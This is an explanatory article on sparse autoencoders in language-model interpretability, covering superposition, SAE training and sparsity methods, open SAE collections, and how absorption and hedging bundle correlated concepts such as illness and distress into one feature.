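# Bundled Features in Sparse Autoencoders and What Steering Shows About Them

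## How a language model stores many concepts in one vector

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that encode its subject and mood, among other things. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split these lists into many learned units called SAE features, each ideally standing for one concept. Another language model usually gives each feature a short label, such as "illness", based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers can then strengthen a feature while the original model runs, which is called steering, and check whether the text changes as the label would lead them to expect.

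Steering a feature often produces the behavior its label suggests. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held a feature related to hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum, the model wrote racist screeds, as expected, but alternated them with disgust at itself and wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The feature's label named a topic but did not indicate this large change in tone.

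That one result does not show where the self-hatred came from. The model may store hostility and shame along overlapping directions, or it may store them separately and the autoencoder merged them. The label may be too narrow for what the feature covers. The feature may also have added only hatred, and later layers, in a model trained to resist such text, may have produced the self-hatred in reaction. Templeton and colleagues lean towards this last explanation when they describe the self-hatred as a response to the screeds, though they did not test it against the others.

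Affect is emotional tone. Psychologists commonly rate it on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Here, the word describes the text and the model activity that goes with it, and does not imply that the model feels anything.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of simple units called neurons, processes each position separately.

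Neither step overwrites the vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each one reads the vector through a linear projection, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer $L$ the vector at a given position is a running sum,

$$x_L = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $u_l$ is whatever layer $l$ added. This running sum is the residual stream. At the top of the stack the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token.

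What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If a researcher adds a vector halfway through the model, every later layer can therefore use it.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and they have to pass their results to just as many neurons in later layers. *Talking Heads* describes an example of this communication in trained models, in which some layers write to a small subspace of the stream and later layers read from it to suppress particular items in the context.

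### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture of a sum from layers to meanings. A concept is a property of the text or situation that the model may represent, such as "illness" or "distress". Under the hypothesis each concept has its own direction $d_i$, a vector of length one, and the activation at a token is approximately

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n,$$

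where $a_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present. The concepts themselves need not be simple functions of the words. Detecting sarcasm may take many layers of nonlinear computation, and the hypothesis covers only the last step, from the strengths to the vector.

A layer can read a concept by taking the dot product of $x$ with $d_i$, that is, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is

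$$d_i \cdot x \approx a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j \,(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from every other active concept, weighted by the cosine of the angle between that concept's direction and $d_i$. The interference is zero if all the directions are perpendicular.

A fair amount of evidence supports the existence of such directions. The oldest well-known example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reviews later work on language models, including a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which a single direction captured positive and negative sentiment across tasks. Other studies it reviews found directions for truth and for refusal. Emotions also seem to be arranged in a regular way. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations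 in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the main axes of variation among a model's emotion vectors correspond to valence and arousal.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that we should expect language models to store concepts linearly, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, whereas a concept stored another way would take several layers to recover.

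The equation does not settle which directions are the concepts, though. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "car". Write their directions as $c$ and $k$, and the same activation has two descriptions:

$$a\,c + b\,k = \tfrac{a+b}{2}(c+k) + \tfrac{a-b}{2}(c-k).$$

The right-hand side is as valid arithmetically as the left. Its units, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", look like mixtures to a human reader, and the 2022 paper treats them that way, but its authors are not confident in any definition of a feature. They provisionally define one as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. If "illness" and "distress" replace "cat" and "car", the right-hand side contains one unit for the two together, and linearity alone does not rule that unit out.

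### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons in language models mostly do not correspond to single concepts. They are a natural place to look for concepts because an MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. The axes of the residual stream are not special in this way, since one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get the same model. In some image models, researchers have found neurons that respond cleanly to curves. But when Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, they found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

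Superposition is the leading explanation for how a language model stores many concepts in one vector. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. A model can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions if its concept directions can overlap slightly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, these directions then cannot all line up with the neurons, and one neuron's axis overlaps with several of them.

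Elhage, Hume and their colleagues showed the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers that stand for the strengths of $n$ concepts. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

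$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

The columns $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ are the concept directions, $b$ is a learned offset, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$.

With five concepts, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stores only the two most important concepts, each in its own dimension. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network stores only two concepts at any sparsity.

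The explanation lies in what an overlap costs. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum is the penalty for leaving concepts out, and the second is the penalty for interference. The second sum squares every overlap, so it penalizes negative overlaps as much as positive ones, and storing more concepts than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU and a single concept fully active, the interference term becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap then adds no penalty, and a slightly negative offset $b_j$ removes the penalty for small positive overlaps too.

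This saving depends on having one concept active at a time, which is usually the case when concepts are sparse. Suppose two unrelated concepts each appear on 1 token in 100. They appear together on 1 token in 10,000, or about 1 in 200 of the tokens on which either appears. On the rest, the ReLU can remove the interference, so sharing space causes little error. The error is smallest for concepts that never appear together, which the toy network places in opposite directions. This calculation does not apply to concepts that often appear together, and training arranges them differently.

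Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the toy model from scratch and ran every setting three times. With 20 concepts and 20 dimensions, each concept got its own dimension at every sparsity, as expected when there are enough dimensions for all of them. A first run at a sparsity of 0.99 had put about 82 percent of the concepts in superposition, but the effect vanished with longer training. With 40 concepts in 20 dimensions, Bal classed 26 percent of the concepts as having their own dimension at a sparsity of 0.3, 2 percent at 0.6 and zero from 0.8 upwards. The same table gives 100 percent at zero sparsity, although 40 concepts cannot each have their own dimension when there are only 20. The measure is a ratio, so a concept that the network has almost entirely dropped can score as highly as one stored cleanly.

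### Three concepts in two dimensions

For three equally important and equally sparse concepts in a plane, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Take three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The cosine between any two of the directions is $-0.5$. The horizontal axis behaves like a polysemantic neuron, since its value is 1 for the first concept and $-0.5$ for each of the others. Reading along the three directions instead gives the following values when each concept is either absent or present at strength 1 and the offset is zero.

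| Concepts present | Activation | Readouts for 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d_1$ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | $d_1 + d_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $0$ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, it is read out exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each reduces the other to half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. These errors are tolerable if two concepts are rarely active together and all three almost never are.

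In the triangle, $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, so subtracting the third direction from an empty activation has the same effect as adding the first two. Someone who tried only to suppress concept 3 would see concepts 1 and 2 appear, each at half strength. This off-target effect comes entirely from how the concepts share the space, since the example involves no autoencoder or incorrect labels.

Real residual streams have far more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 0.016 (one over the square root of the dimension), compared with 0.5 for the triangle. If 50 other concepts are active at full strength, their random overlaps add up to an error of around 0.11. However, learned directions are not random. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings in Claude 3 Sonnet tend to point in similar directions, so interference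 should be greatest between related concepts.

### How far to trust the picture

The linear representation and superposition hypotheses are both working assumptions. The 2022 paper calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suggests that the neat geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy model. Its best argument that superposition occurs in real models is that both the toy model and trained networks contain clean neurons alongside polysemantic ones. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adopts the superposition hypothesis, cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which they arise incidentally from regularisation (a training penalty that favours sparse activity) or from noise, even when the network has enough dimensions.

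Some concepts may also need a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single line. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) raise this possibility in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* to explain features that matter only in combination. If so, adding one direction to the stream would move the model along only one of those dimensions, and the change in the text would be a poor guide to the whole concept.

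## How a sparse autoencoder separates overlapping concepts

If the superposition picture is right, a model's activations contain its concept directions, but nobody knows in advance which directions they are. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a very large number of activations, assuming that only a few concepts are active on any one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) derives this approach from superposition. Because superposition depends on concepts being sparse, it should be possible to recover their directions by looking for a set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any given activation. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and researchers had been studying it since the 1990s.

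*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct approach, training language models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. The paper explains this with an example in which a single on-off neuron helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires in one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours a neuron that fires in two situations. Training on squared error need not, which is one reason to train a separate network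 on the finished model's activations.

### The algorithm

The researcher runs the language model over a large body of text and records the activation vector $x$ at one layer for many tokens. Bricken and colleagues sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them. The autoencoder then turns each vector into a list of feature activations,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

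and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each feature. The dot product of that row with the activation, shifted by the offset $b_e$, gives the feature's score before the ReLU. The vector $b_d$ is a baseline that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The decoder directions $d_i$ make up the dictionary.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

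$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the feature activations, weighted by $\lambda$. The language model does not change while the autoencoder is trained, and nobody gives the autoencoder a list of concepts to find.

### Why the dictionary is large and few features fire

Because a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions, researchers make the dictionary several times, and sometimes hundreds of times, larger than the activation vector.

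With that many directions, however, good reconstruction is not enough to identify the right decomposition. The three directions at 120 degrees in the earlier example add up to zero, so adding 0.4 to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (1.4, 0.4, 0.4) therefore describe the same vector. The L1 penalty is 1 for the first and 2.2 for the second, so minimizing the loss selects the first.

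This choice is correct only if few concepts are actually active. When all three concepts are present at full strength, they sum to the zero vector, just as they do when none are present, so the sparsest description wrongly includes no concepts.

### What the training loss trades off

Suppose the dictionary already contains the three correct directions, and concepts 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. An encoder that projects the input onto those directions gives features 1 and 2 an activation of 0.5 each. The reconstructed vector is half as long as the original, so the squared error is 0.25, and the activations have an L1 norm of 1. The table compares this result with other possible feature activations on the same token.

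| Feature activations | Squared error | L1 cost | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both at 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Both at 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Both at 1 (the true strengths) | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| One extra feature for the pair, at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If both features fire at strength $s$, the loss is $(1-s)^2 + 2\lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 1 - \lambda$. This underestimation of the true strengths, called shrinkage, always occurs because lowering the strengths slightly from their true values reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

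The encoder also cannot set the best value for each token separately, because it applies the same weights and offsets to every token. Multiplying its readings by 2/3 and adding 1/3 would keep the reading for a concept on its own at 1 and reduce the error on the pair to about 0.11. But all three features would then fire at 1/3 on tokens where none of the concepts is present, which would add 1 to the L1 penalty without improving the reconstruction. Most tokens are like this when concepts are sparse, so the change would usually raise the total loss.

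The last row of the table uses a fourth feature that points along $d_1 + d_2$. Using this feature gives the lowest loss at both values of $\lambda$, although it represents two concepts. Whether it is worth including in the dictionary depends on how often the two concepts appear together.

### When a feature fires and what it writes

An SAE feature has an encoder row in $W$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which training can set independently. The encoder row determines which tokens the feature fires on. The decoder direction is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, and researchers also add this direction to the residual stream when steering.

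In trained autoencoders, a feature's encoder and decoder directions often differ considerably. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the 2023 work on another one-layer model. In a comment published with that work, he reports that the median cosine between a feature's encoder and decoder was only 0.5. Bricken and colleagues found several features for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). The features' decoder directions were close together, but their encoder rows tilted away from one another, which reduced confusion between the features.

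Suppose a model stores "illness" and "distress" along directions with a cosine of 0.8. An encoder that simply copied the illness direction would give a reading of 0.8 on text that is distressed but has nothing to do with illness. To read 1 for illness and 0 for distress, the encoder row has to be

$$w = \frac{d_{\text{illness}} - 0.8\, d_{\text{distress}}}{0.36},$$

and its cosine with the illness direction is only 0.6. The feature then never fires on distress alone. Its decoder direction still overlaps heavily with distress, however, and a later layer that reads along the distress direction picks up 0.8 for every unit a researcher adds.

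Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature fires, so they mostly describe the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. In this example, steering could make the text more distressed even though the label "illness" would be accurate and the autoencoder would have found the model's own direction exactly.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty is the oldest of the four methods in common use. Besides causing shrinkage, it has a loophole. If the autoencoder halves a feature's activation and doubles the length of its decoder vector, the reconstruction stays the same but the feature's penalty halves. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Released SAEs use both conventions, so anyone who steers with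 a raw decoder vector needs to check its length, because doubling the length doubles the push at the same steering coefficient.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI developed for language models, drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ highest-scoring features on each token and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink activations, but a comma gets as many features as a word in a complicated argument. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so $k$ becomes an average and some tokens can have more active features than others.

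JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$ that it learns during training:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a toy example of why this helps. When a concept is absent, interference scatters its readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings cluster around 2. To ignore readings below 1, a plain ReLU needs an offset of −1, which also reduces a reading of 2 to 1. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 leaves the 2 unchanged.

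JumpReLU autoencoders usually replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features, so the penalty no longer depends on how strongly each feature activates. A small change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty provides no useful gradient for training the thresholds. *Gemma Scope* (2024) therefore trains them with an approximate gradient, called a straight-through estimator. It describes JumpReLU as a slight improvement on the alternatives in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, so the choice of method probably matters less than the settings below.

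### What L0 and width control

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. TopK and BatchTopK set it directly, while the two penalties set it indirectly through $\lambda$. Researchers use a wide range of values. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares autoencoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model at L0 values from about 20 to about 640.

A higher L0 generally allows a more faithful reconstruction, but how much it helps depends on the measure. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 models at L0 values of 80 and 160. The higher value made little difference to the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explained, but the model generally predicted text better when the reconstruction was put back into it. Even a small reconstruction error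 can therefore affect later layers.

A lower L0 makes each token easier to describe but does not guarantee cleaner features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that sparser autoencoders tend to concentrate more of their total activation in a few dominant features. In GPT-2 Small, this held for 17 of the 18 combinations of width and architecture they compared. They leave open whether stronger sparsity breaks features into finer units or mostly suppresses the weaker ones.

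A dictionary's width, or number of features, affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts. In Bricken and colleagues' 2023 work, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64 text, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They call this feature splitting. According to Zhang and Wang, an autoencoder with too few features misses concepts or covers several with one feature, and if it has too many, some never fire or duplicate others.

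Nobody knows the ideal width for a real model, and a wider dictionary can perform worse. He and colleagues found that, on the outputs of attention steps, their dictionaries of 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less stably than those of 16,000 at the same L0.

### The one-layer results of 2023

Bricken and colleagues worked with a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's MLP, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

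One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share rises to 98 percent when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25 percent when it is barely active. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. When the researchers trained a second model from a different random starting point, its autoencoder had a feature whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

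To check more than hand-picked cases, one of the researchers rated features and neurons on a scale up to 14 without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the full range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single concept when only their top examples are considered. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers also had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each feature and neuron, then use it to guess which next tokens that unit makes more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent by chance.

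An autoencoder could be picking up patterns in the text that have nothing to do with how the model works. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the model's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. This autoencoder produced many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. I think a feature's effects on the model's output are better evidence in any such study, because the autoencoder isn't trained on them. When the researchers held a feature at a high value, the generated text matched their interpretation of it.

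In "Towards Monosemanticity," replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to prediction, or 94.5 percent with the largest dictionary. The researchers do not believe that their features are completely monosemantic, and they suspect that some mixing is hidden in the weak activations. A feature at a slight angle to the ideal direction would match its concept when strongly active but respond inconsistently when weakly active. The researchers also found no single metric for whether an autoencoder has worked.

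### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is an easy case because its features act almost directly on the output. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

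About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features. In the smallest dictionary, 2 percent never fired.

The researchers again compared features with neurons. For 82 percent of the features they checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and its explanations predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons'. Many features were also more abstract than those found in 2023. One fired on many kinds of coding errors in several programming languages, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose.

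Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features before it had one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Several broader features can together identify a specific concept that has no feature of its own, so the absence of a separate feature for, say, "distress about illness" is weak evidence about what the model itself represents.

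Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Their training text contained no conversations in the format the model uses with its users, although they steered the model in that format. They also consider the training loss only a proxy for interpretability, and acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

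### Open collections in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic built its autoencoders for Claude, a proprietary model, so most outside research relies on open collections of autoencoders. He et al. compare the main collections, including their own.

| Collection | Language models | Where the SAEs read | Features per SAE | Sparsity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
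| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 to 256,000 | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | 32,000 to 80,000 | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU |

Researchers still use the older collections alongside their successors. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) analyses autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, as well as Llama Scope. In June 2026, He and colleagues promised to release the weights for Qwen3-Instruct SAE in the following months.

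The collections also cover different kinds of models. Qwen-Scope covers base models, which are trained only to continue text, and Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers versions trained further to follow instructions. Gemma Scope mainly covers base models, with a few autoencoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Instruction tuning can change how a model responds to steering, so a feature from a base model's autoencoder may have a different effect in an instruction-tuned model even if its label still fits.

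## Why training can join two concepts in one feature

In superposition, a model mostly uses overlapping directions for concepts that rarely appear together. An SAE can separate these directions fairly easily because its training data include many examples where one is active without the other.

SAE training tends to join concepts that often appear together. The result is a bundled feature, an SAE feature whose decoder direction contains two or more concepts that could vary separately. The SAE's training loss can be lower when one feature covers both concepts, even if the model stores them along perpendicular directions that don't interfere with each other. A bundled feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself blends those concepts.

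Emotional tone is a likely candidate for bundling because particular tones tend to occur with particular subjects. For example, passages often express distress when they are about serious illness and happiness when they are about weddings.

### Content and affect in a two-concept model

Suppose a model stores a content concept, such as illness, and an affect, such as distress, along perpendicular unit directions $c$ and $a$. Each concept has strength 1 whenever it is present, and distress appears on half of the illness tokens and nowhere else. The activation is then $c$ on half of the illness tokens, $c + a$ on the other half, and zero on all other tokens, so the averages below cover only the illness tokens.

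With one feature for each concept, the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. Neutral tokens activate one feature, for an L1 penalty of 1, and distressed tokens activate two, for a penalty of 2. The average penalty is 1.5.

Now suppose the dictionary keeps $c$ but replaces $a$ with the unit direction $(c+a)/\sqrt2$. On a distressed token, this mixed feature can reconstruct the whole activation by itself, firing at $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. The average sparsity penalty falls to $(1 + 1.414)/2 = 1.207$, and one feature fires per token instead of an average of 1.5. Reconstruction is still perfect, so the dictionary with the mixed feature has the lower training loss.

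A simple encoder can produce this pattern. The row $c - a$ gives 1 on neutral tokens and 0 on distressed ones, while the row $\sqrt2\,a$ gives 0 on neutral tokens and 1.414 on distressed ones. The feature whose decoder adds only illness therefore does not fire when illness comes with distress. The other feature's encoder detects only distress, but its decoder adds illness and distress in equal parts. This is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general concept and the general concept's own feature stops firing there.

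The absorbed pair reduces total activation whenever distress accompanies any nonzero share $q$ of the illness tokens. The average total per illness token is $1 + q$ with separate features and about $1 + 0.41q$ with the absorbed pair. This reduction is only worthwhile if distress rarely appears without illness, because the absorbed pair cannot rebuild $a$ on its own and leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this error outweighs the saving once distress appears alone more than about once for every eight times it appears with illness. A third feature for distress alone would remove the error and make the mixed feature worthwhile again.

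Next, suppose the SAE has room for only one feature. To keep the calculation short, assume a tied encoder, which reads along the same direction that the decoder writes, and leave out the offsets and the sparsity penalty. A unit direction $d$ rebuilds $x$ as $(d \cdot x)\,d$, with a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The best direction is therefore the one that maximizes the average of $(d \cdot x)^2$, which equals $d^{\top} M d$ with

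$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the shares of tokens that contain illness and distress, respectively, and the off-diagonal entries are the share that contain both. The maximum is at the top eigenvector of $M$, which is about $0.85\,c + 0.53\,a$ and has eigenvalue 1.31. If distress accompanies 90 percent of the illness tokens, the cosines become 0.73 with illness and 0.69 with distress, which is close to an even mixture. An SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts into one feature because this lowers the reconstruction error, an effect called hedging. A more flexible encoder would not prevent this, because $d \cdot x$ is already the best possible strength for every token.

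| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | L1 cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $a$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| $c$ and $(c+a)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.21 | 0 |
| $c$ only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $0.85\,c + 0.53\,a$ only | 1 | 1.11 | 0.19 |

In both cases, the bundled feature fires most strongly on distressed passages about illness. The absorbed feature fires only on these passages, while the hedged one fires at 1.38 on distressed passages and at 0.85 on neutral ones.

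### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced the same arrangement by training an SAE on artificial data. The data contained four concepts with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One concept appeared on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When the concepts appeared independently, an SAE with four features recovered all four. The researchers then restricted one of the rarer concepts to inputs that also contained the common one. The common concept's feature still wrote the right direction, but it stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's feature wrote the sum of both concepts' directions. The other two concepts, which still appeared independently, kept clean features.

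The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss. The proof represents partial absorption with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and shows that the L1 penalty falls by $\delta$ on every token that contains both concepts, with no loss of accuracy. By this calculation, full absorption in the illness example would lower the penalty from 1.5 to 1.0 rather than to 1.21. The results differ because the proof lets the absorbing feature's decoder vector grow longer than one, exploiting the loophole that Bricken and colleagues closed. With unit vectors, the penalty still falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so absorption still lowers the loss.

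Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters and trained linear probes on its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one concept along one direction. For each letter, they looked in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the feature that best matched the probe. None of the autoencoders was as accurate as the probes.

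One feature at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature usually does.

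Chanin and colleagues tested whether this small component mattered to the model. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other feature did. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. This is strong evidence for absorption in a real model, since it shows what the model uses and not just how the directions line up. It also shows that a second concept can matter even at a cosine of 0.12. Steering with such a feature also adds the second concept, in proportion to the steering coefficient.

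They measured how often absorption happens by dividing the number of clear cases by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. A case counts only if all the letter's main features are inactive and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has a much larger effect than the rest. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including hundreds of public ones and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measured rate is probably too low, because it misses cases in which several features absorb the letter together or the main feature still fires weakly. The method also does not work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to another token position.

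The word "short" always starts with S, but illness does not always come with distress, and distress varies in strength. The paper's other experiments on artificial data suggest that absorption weakens under these conditions without disappearing. When the rarer concept appeared alone 5 percent of the time, the common concept's feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs containing both concepts, and the rarer concept's feature supplied the remaining third. When the strength of the common concept varied, its feature fired weakly on inputs containing both and shut off if the concept was weak enough.

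Affect could also be the more general concept, since distress appears in passages about bereavement, war and debt as well as illness. If passages about a terminal diagnosis are nearly always distressed, the "terminal diagnosis" feature could absorb part of the distress direction, just as the "short" feature absorbed "starts with S". A general distress feature would then not activate on those passages, and someone using it to check for distress could wrongly conclude that there was none.

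### Hedging when there are too few features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single feature on two perpendicular concepts and varied how the concepts appeared together. When the concepts were independent, the feature matched the more common one exactly. When the second appeared only with the first, in 20 percent of the inputs containing the first, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first, close to the 0.24 given by the eigenvector calculation above. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent this mixing, because including a concept that never appeared alone did not make the feature fire more often.

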